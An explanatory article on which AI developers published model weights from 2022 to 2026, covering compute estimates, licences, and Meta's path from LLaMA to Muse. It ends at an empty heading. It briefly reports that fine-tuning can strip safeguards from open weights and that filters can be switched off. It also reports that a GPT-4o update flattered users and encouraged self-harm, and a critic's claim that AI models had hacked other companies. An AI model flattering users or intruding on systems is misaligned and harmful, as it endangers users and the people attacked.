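# Which AI developers publish their model weights: open and closed releases from 2022 to 2025

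## What it means to publish a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one word fragment at a time. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, then decide how other people may use it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and several others have put trained models online for anyone to download.

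A model's weights are the numbers the network learned in training. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also shares its data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Outsiders use the model, if at all, through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the developer's servers.

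### Weights and what it takes to run them

A neural network turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They begin as random values. During training, a program compares the network's predictions of the next word fragment with the real text, across trillions of fragments, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the predictions. Because the weights capture everything the model has learned, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to them as the part of a release that matters most for governance. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of training without paying for it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

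Running a model takes more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what else a user needs: the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the network works on; a full account of the architecture, meaning how the layers of the network fit together; and enough code to run the model on any input. These usually come with the download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, posts its 2026 model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and users can load it with free software and a few lines of commands.

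Hardware is the harder part of running a large model. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights), so each one occupies about four and a half bits. At sixteen bits, a common precision for training, the download would be 5.6 terabytes. The analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes K3 as impractical to run locally. IBM's Granite models have 30 billion parameters or fewer. At four and a half bits per parameter, the largest would need about 17 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. People without the hardware for a large model can rent it from a cloud company and load the weights there.

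### Total parameters, active parameters and training compute

Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. These mixture-of-experts models split some of their layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. A "dense" model, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count covers everything in the download, while its active count covers only the weights that process any one token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B includes both figures, 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active.

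A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count determines how much memory a user needs, since the router may send the next token to any expert. The number of parameters active for each token largely determines how much arithmetic that token takes, and so the model's speed and running cost. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a sevenfold rise in the use of mixture-of-experts designs.

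Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, each trillion tokens of training comes to 6 × 22 billion × 1 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A dense model with 235 billion parameters would need nearly eleven times as much for the same text. A very large total can therefore go with fairly modest training compute, and comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model on total parameters alone is misleading. Where a developer keeps N or D secret, outsiders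 have to estimate C by other means.

### What a copy allows that an API does not

An API user sends every request to someone else's computers. A person with the weights can run the model on their own computers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this keeps sensitive data away from third parties. A hospital, for example, could use a model on patient records that it is not allowed to send off-site.

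A researcher with a copy of the weights can also inspect the language model by running it alone, reading the probability it assigns to every possible next token, and studying the activity inside the network. A closed chat product returns text, and Michaelov and colleagues stress that this text comes from a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, filters and web search, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer. They conclude that closed models are of no use for research on internal mechanisms. Some questions require the training data or code as well as the weights.

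Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Users have adapted open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they run the process themselves and can check the training examples or refuse the job. Developers have no such control over downloaded copies, so users can also train away the safeguards.

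Finally, a downloaded copy of the weights stays the same and stays available. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nominally the same models, differed by up to 60% in how well they told whether a number was prime. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the tests on them. A laboratory that stored an open-weight model in 2023 could still run it today.

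### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places model releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with several levels in between. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with newer examples. The table combines the two scales and lists weights on request separately, though Solaiman treats this as a restriction that a developer can add to a downloadable model.

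| Release option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | At most a paper and some chosen outputs | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Hosted app | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Weights on request | A copy, if the developer approves the application | OPT-175B (Meta) |
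| Downloadable weights | A copy for anyone | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights with data and code | A copy, plus the means to study or repeat the training | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

A model can move along this scale. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and released them in stages over nine months. A model can also move without its developer's consent. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service while it prepared to release the weights, which leaked after 12 days. Weights available on request can also leak, because an approved user can pass the files on. Solaiman therefore calls gating unreliable as a technical measure, though she still counts it as a barrier to sharing.

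The open end of the scale is harder to define. Solaiman classed BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers, as fully open because the project shared every component. Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts how people may use it. They disagree about whether openness depends on what the developer releases or on what users may do with it.

### Open-weight and open-source

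Many companies call their downloadable models "open source". That term has a settled meaning in software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation. On 28 October 2024 the organisation released a definition for AI (Open Source Initiative, 2024). Under this definition, anyone must be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

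Few well-known models meet this standard. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's older T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. The volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass with a different licence.

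The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires a description of all the training data, but not always the data itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers keep it secret "makes no sense". The Initiative replies that developers can lawfully train on medical records and much other material that they cannot lawfully publish, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Schneier has a point about scrutiny, since a description cannot be searched for errors the way a dataset can. But the dispute makes little difference to how the main developers are classified, because the models that failed the Initiative's looser test would also fail his.

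Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, open-weight models without such disclosure were downloaded more than models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### Permissive and custom licences

A permissive licence is a standard text, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that allows almost any use, change and resale. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) grants each recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" to copy, adapt and distribute the work. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.

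A custom licence is one the developer writes, with conditions attached. A typical condition, in the terms for Llama 2, required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release to obtain a separate licence from Meta (Fortune, 2023). Such a clause affects only a handful of companies, but it means the licence is not open source, because an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour (Open Source Initiative, *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) sorts the usual conditions into revenue limits, branding requirements and banned uses.

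It is uncertain how much legal force these terms have. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of them, and RedMonk adds that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all. Even if the terms are valid, they are difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

### Why publication is final

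In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose August 2025 release the company cannot reverse. People now download that model more than three million times a month.

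Hugging Face and other hosts can delete a model's files, which Bengio and colleagues think would stop many casual users from finding them. Anyone who already has the files can keep using them and post them elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. Under Apache 2.0, the developer also cannot legally revoke permission to use the original, because the copyright grant is irrevocable.

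The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that runs an API can check who its customers are, log their requests, limit how many they send, and cut off those who break its rules. It can also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. Casper and colleagues observe that developers can publish such filters alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

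Download counts are most of what remains visible, and they are a poor guide to how models are used. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day and still found implausibly high figures for models from before 2023, because automated software keeps downloading them. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, repeatedly download a small 2022 model from Meta that hardly anyone uses. For many of their analyses, the researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's release. Even an accurate count doesn't show what people did with a model or how many copies they passed on.

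An API gives a developer only partial control over its model. Users share passwords, and Solaiman notes that attackers can exploit some systems through queries alone. That control also depends on keeping the weights secret, because the developer could not recall a stolen model, just as it cannot recall a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

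## 2022: OPT and BLOOM beside the unreleased models of Google and OpenAI

At the start of 2022, the best-known large language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had sold access to it through an API since 2020 but kept the weights private. The models the public could download were far smaller. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) knew of only five projects that had published dense models larger than GPT-2 (2019), the largest with 13 billion parameters. By the end of the year, several groups had released models of roughly GPT-3's size.

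### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with largely the same design and training settings as OpenAI's. In May 2022 Meta let anyone download the versions up to 66 billion parameters. It gave the weights of OPT-175B only to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. OPT-175B was therefore not strictly an open-weight model, though other research groups usually counted it as open.

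Zhang and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to study problems such as bias and toxicity, which is hard to do through an API. They also wanted to save the energy others would use to repeat the work. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 500 for GPT-3. They limited access because they considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and thought researchers should measure its faults first.

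Meta also published its training code and the engineers' logbook. The training run used 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. Several times, the training loss (the model's prediction error) rose sharply, and the engineers returned to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. These details, which papers usually leave out, gave other groups a realistic idea of how much staff time a run of this size takes.

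### BLOOM

BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, came from BigScience, a research collaboration that grew out of Hugging Face and the French language-technology community. The paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,200 people registered as participants and that hundreds contributed directly. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips at Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer, and a French public grant covered the computing time.

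Most large models of the time were trained mainly on English text. BigScience trained BLOOM on 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, but the quality of its translations varied widely by language. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, BLOOM scored 40.3 from Arabic into English, compared with 25.5 for a small version of Meta's dedicated translation model M2M-100. Between Swahili and Yoruba, which made up very little of the training data, BLOOM scored about 1.

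BigScience let anyone download BLOOM and use it free of charge, provided they kept to the licence for the weights. That licence contains 13 restrictions on use, based on the project's ethical charter and its assessment of what the model was suitable for. It explicitly covers fine-tuning and distillation (training another model on BLOOM's outputs) as well as direct use. The code is under Apache 2.0, without these restrictions.

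### EleutherAI and Tsinghua University

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022 under a permissive licence. Black and colleagues, who developed it, believed it was then the largest dense model of its type with public weights. They also published a copy of the model from every 1,000 steps of training so that others could study how its abilities developed. Other developers often cited safety as a reason to keep weights private, but Black and colleagues argued that secrecy was not enough to prevent misuse and mainly stopped researchers outside a few organisations from studying the models.

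Tsinghua University in Beijing trained GLM-130B with the start-up Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, between May and July 2022. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*GLM-130B*, 2022) chose 130 billion parameters because that was the most they could fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte chips. At full precision, OPT-175B and BLOOM needed a server with twice the memory, which few university groups had. By storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, Zeng and colleagues could also run GLM-130B on four gaming graphics cards with almost no loss of accuracy.

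### What Google, DeepMind and OpenAI kept back

Google and its sister company DeepMind described their strongest language models in papers but did not release the weights. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March 2022, had 70 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. When Zhang and colleagues compared published scores, PaLM generally did better than the other models, even after they accounted for its size.

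In 2022 OpenAI offered text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, early models in the GPT-3.5 series, through its API without disclosing their parameter counts. On 30 November it launched ChatGPT, a free chat app that ran on another GPT-3.5 model.

### How the open models scored

Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's OPT-175B the tests that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. It was also more likely to produce toxic text, probably because its training data included many unmoderated social media discussions.

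The open models compare less well with Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gets 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Zeng and colleagues put GLM-130B 0.9 points above GPT-3 and 12.7 points above BLOOM, so GLM-130B scored about 45% and BLOOM about 32%.

Developers chose their own tests and prompts, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University therefore tested 30 models on the same 16 core tasks in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They had the weights of ten models, including OPT-175B, and used APIs to test 17 more. Anthropic and the partners Microsoft and Nvidia gave them private access to the other three. They could not test PaLM, and the study did not include Chinchilla, so the results probably understate the lead of the closed models.

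OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on accuracy, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came next, but neither was available to the public. OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall.

The gap depended on the task. On most of the core tasks, the best open model scored within about five points of the best closed one, and GLM-130B had the top score, 95.5%, at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The open models were much weaker on tasks that required knowledge or reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 scored 62%, and no other model reached 37%. On school mathematics problems, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 35%, while no other model exceeded 16%.

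Some of these gaps depend heavily on the format of the questions. On the science test OpenBookQA, Liang and colleagues found Anthropic's model 39 points ahead of OPT-175B when the prompt listed all the answers together, as in an exam. The lead fell to 11 points when they used the best format for each model. The exact sizes of the gaps between open and closed models are therefore unreliable, though the ranking of the leading models is fairly reliable.

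### Why a model as large as GPT-3 could be weak

Until 2022, most developers followed a result that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. It implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. So models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while the training text stayed around 300 billion tokens.

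Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this advice by training more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, so larger models were trained on less text. Each budget had a best model size, and both smaller and larger models did worse. As budgets rose, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the text. The usual rule of thumb, repeated in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is about 20 tokens per parameter.

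Hoffmann and colleagues summed up the pattern in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger model (higher N) reduces only A/N^α, and more training text (higher D) reduces only B/D^β. GPT-3 had so many parameters and so little training text that B/D^β was the larger term, so adding parameters would have helped little.

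GPT-3's training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI would have needed roughly four trillion tokens, and more than twelve times the compute, to make good use of 175 billion parameters.

DeepMind tested this prediction at full scale with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as its earlier model Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU and was also cheaper to run. These were the only two large runs that Hoffmann and colleagues could compare directly, though the smaller experiments were consistent with this result.

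The table compares the open models with GPT-3 and DeepMind's two models. The token counts come from the developers' papers or are calculated from the training settings in them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Access in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | API |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | Weights on request |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | Public weights |
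| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | Public weights |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 470 billion | 24 | Public weights |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | Unreleased |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Unreleased |

Because Meta copied GPT-3, OPT was also trained on too little text for its size. BigScience learned of the Chinchilla result while BLOOM was still in training and added 25 billion tokens, but by the Chinchilla rule of thumb the model needed about three trillion more. GPT-NeoX-20B had a good ratio of training tokens to parameters, but its training used only about a tenth of Chinchilla's compute.

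By the same formula, Chinchilla took only about one and a half times as much compute as BLOOM, yet it scored more than twice as high on MMLU. BLOOM's training on many languages probably explains part of the difference, since MMLU is in English. Even so, the open models were behind largely because of how their developers had used their compute, and a later project could correct that without using much more.

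OpenAI and Anthropic had another advantage because they had further trained their leading closed models, text-davinci-002 and the 52-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues thought this helped explain why Anthropic's model did better than open models three times its size. They knew of no open model trained much on human preferences. When Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-175B a direct instruction, it tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. BigScience did release BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on a large collection of written tasks, which did much better than the original on tasks left out of its fine-tuning.

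The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta did this in 2023 with LLaMA, its next major release.

### Who published, and who did not

Most organizations that published large models in 2022 were research groups with no product to protect. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience began. Meta, though a company, did not sell access to a language model, and it presented OPT as a research tool. OpenAI earned money from its API, and anyone with its models' weights could have offered the same service.

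The ten open models in Liang and colleagues' study include a 100-billion-parameter model from Yandex, the Russian search company, and two from Google. Google published one of these, the 20-billion-parameter UL2, but withheld PaLM, which was 27 times larger.

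## Meta: from the LLaMA leak to Muse Spark Open

### LLaMA and the leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest on 1.4 trillion tokens, close to the ratio of tokens to parameters that DeepMind had recommended with Chinchilla, and the smallest on one trillion, or about 150 tokens per parameter. The 65-billion-parameter model took roughly 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than twice as much as GPT-3. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, about 20 points higher than GPT-3 and 4 points lower than Chinchilla. Meta had fixed the main fault of OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3, without using much more compute.

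Meta kept OPT-175B's access rules for LLaMA. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence prohibited commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them through the file-sharing network BitTorrent (ETCentric, *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*). Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub, but copies kept circulating.

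On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senior members of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the LLaMA leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They also complained that Meta had done little to stop LLaMA from helping criminals. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it.

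The comparison was a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to act as a public assistant and turn down such requests, while LLaMA was a raw text predictor intended for researchers. But once the weights were public, the intended audience no longer mattered, and the senators were right that Meta's paper and documentation barely considered that possibility. In their letter, they granted that access to a full model allows research that closed systems make difficult, and that open models could keep a few companies from dominating the field. They did not argue that all models should stay closed.

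VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Six weeks later Meta released its next model to anyone who accepted the licence.

### Llama 2 and its licence

Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Companies could now build products on Meta's model without paying for it, except Google and the few others with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta kept that limit in later licenses, including the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. Because Meta counts users only in the month before a release, a start-up that passes the limit a year later keeps its rights to that version.

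Another term of the Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped this ban a year later with Llama 3.1. Developers could then train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name and displayed the words "Built with Llama".

Meta also released chat versions of Llama 2, trained on more than a million human judgements about which of two answers was better. Hardly any open models had been trained this way in 2022. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.9%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to finish safety testing.

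### Llama 3.1 405B

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model so far and the first open-weight model to score close to the best closed models on a wide range of standard tests. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The approximation for training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about 45 times as much as the largest Llama 2 and 120 times as much as GPT-3. Meta chose the model's size by running its own version of DeepMind's Chinchilla experiment and extending the trend to the budget it planned to spend. The trend pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. That is twice the Chinchilla figure, probably in part because Meta used different training data.

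The run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over one 54-day period, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to do major manual work only three times, far less often than during OPT-175B's much smaller run.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship, was ten weeks old when Llama 3.1 came out. Meta published these scores for the two models and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

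| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 89.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 88.6% | 85.6% | 88.0% |

Most of the differences are too small to mean much, but Claude led by eight points on GPQA. Strong models' MMLU scores were close to the maximum by then, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. When Meta asked people to compare answers, they preferred GPT-4o's 29% of the time and Llama's 19%, and judged the rest to be ties. So GPT-4o was probably somewhat better in ordinary use, but the gap was far smaller than in 2022.

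Running such a large dense model was expensive. At sixteen bits per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than a standard server with eight H100 chips can hold. Meta therefore also published a version that stores most of the weights in eight bits each and fits on one such server.

### Zuckerberg's reasons for publishing

On the day of the release, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The letter uses "open source" loosely, since Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced proprietary versions of Unix. He wrote that developers want to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data private, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or terms. He also wrote that running Llama 3.1 405B costs about half as much as running GPT-4o.

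Zuckerberg expected publishing Llama's weights to benefit Meta itself. Meta's apps depend on iPhones, and he resented Apple's fees and its power to block features, so he did not want another company to have the same control over Meta's AI products. He also expected outsiders to build tools and make chips run Llama faster, which would save Meta money, as publishing its data-centre designs had. He thought publishing any one model gave away little advantage, because competitors would soon have something as good.

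On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders can examine open models for faults, and that governments and large companies can use the same models to defend themselves, with more computing power than most criminals have. The second argument is plausible for filtering spam but less convincing for attacks that need to succeed only once. He also argued that closing models would not keep the technology from China, because its spies could steal the weights.

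Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. In 2024, he said on a podcast that publication might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed enough (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

### Does an advertising company gain from cheap models?

The letter's commercial argument depends on how Meta makes its money. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with companies that sell access to closed models, writing that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest". About 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024 came from advertising. If language models became cheap, Meta would pay less for technology it needs in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, while OpenAI would lose part of its main source of income.

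This was broadly accurate in 2024. Some companies that hosted Llama shared revenue with Meta, according to a court filing TechCrunch reported on in March 2025, but the sums were presumably tiny compared with Meta's advertising sales.

The argument is better at explaining why Meta could afford to publish its models than why it chose to. Google also gets most of its revenue from advertising, yet it kept its Gemini models closed. Unlike Meta, Google runs a large cloud business that sells access to models, so perhaps Meta's lack of such a business mattered more than its advertising. Meta could also benefit from cheap models without publishing its own, as long as someone else published theirs. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports a simpler explanation from doubters, who thought Meta had come late to the field and was giving away a powerful model to weaken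 the companies ahead of it. This fits Zuckerberg's own reasoning fairly well, since a company with a clear lead would give up much more by publishing. On either account, Meta would have less reason to publish if it caught up with its competitors or began to sell access itself.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 as two mixture-of-experts models. Scout had 109 billion parameters and Maverick had 400 billion, each with 17 billion active. Meta also described a third model, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters and 288 billion active. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it to train Maverick by distillation.

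At launch, Meta advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. When LMArena tested the published weights, they ranked 32nd. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, critics also alleged that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied training on test sets. The LMArena episode is better established than that allegation, and it was damaging in itself because developers choosing a model had relied on a ranking that did not apply to the version they could get.

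In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta never released it. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published another essay, this time about "personal superintelligence", his term for AI far more capable than people that helps each user pursue their own goals. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because such systems would raise new safety concerns. Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less. The safety reason was consistent with Zuckerberg's 2024 podcast remark. But nothing Meta had built by July 2025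 was close to superintelligence, and its latest models had disappointed people by being too weak. The statement seems more like preparation for a different policy than a response to any particular danger.

### Muse Spark and the return to selling access

The first model from Wang's group, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026 without public weights. People could use it in Meta's app and website, and selected customers got a private preview of the API. Every Llama model Meta had offered to the public was downloadable, but the company had withheld other models, including the speech generator Voicebox in 2023. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* therefore mistakenly calls Muse Spark Meta's first AI model without open weights. According to *Life After Llama*, the switch to a closed model worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

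Muse Spark brought Meta much closer to its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that the model scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, compared with 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark came first on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, with 42.8%. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long, largely autonomous tasks.

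Over the summer Meta opened an API to developers and added Muse Code, a coding tool. It was now selling access to models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 cost less to run than all but one model of similar ability. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories' prices had "very high margins", and the article points out that Meta can cover losses with advertising revenue. A cheap API puts pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, as a free model does, but lets Meta keep the weights private. This weakens the business case Zuckerberg had made two years earlier for publishing them.

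Even so, Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face (2026) describes it as a distilled version of Muse, small enough for people to run on their own machines. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of the conditions Meta attached to Llama. Meta also promised that day to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

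Zuckerberg explained the policy in a 6,500-word essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) summarises its main argument, that a few companies or governments could gain too much power if they alone controlled advanced AI. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

The newspaper quoted two critics. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked how Meta could expect to control systems smarter than people when AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Lane's objection applies more to the model Meta published in October than to one under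 Apache 2.0, which anyone may change and resell.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

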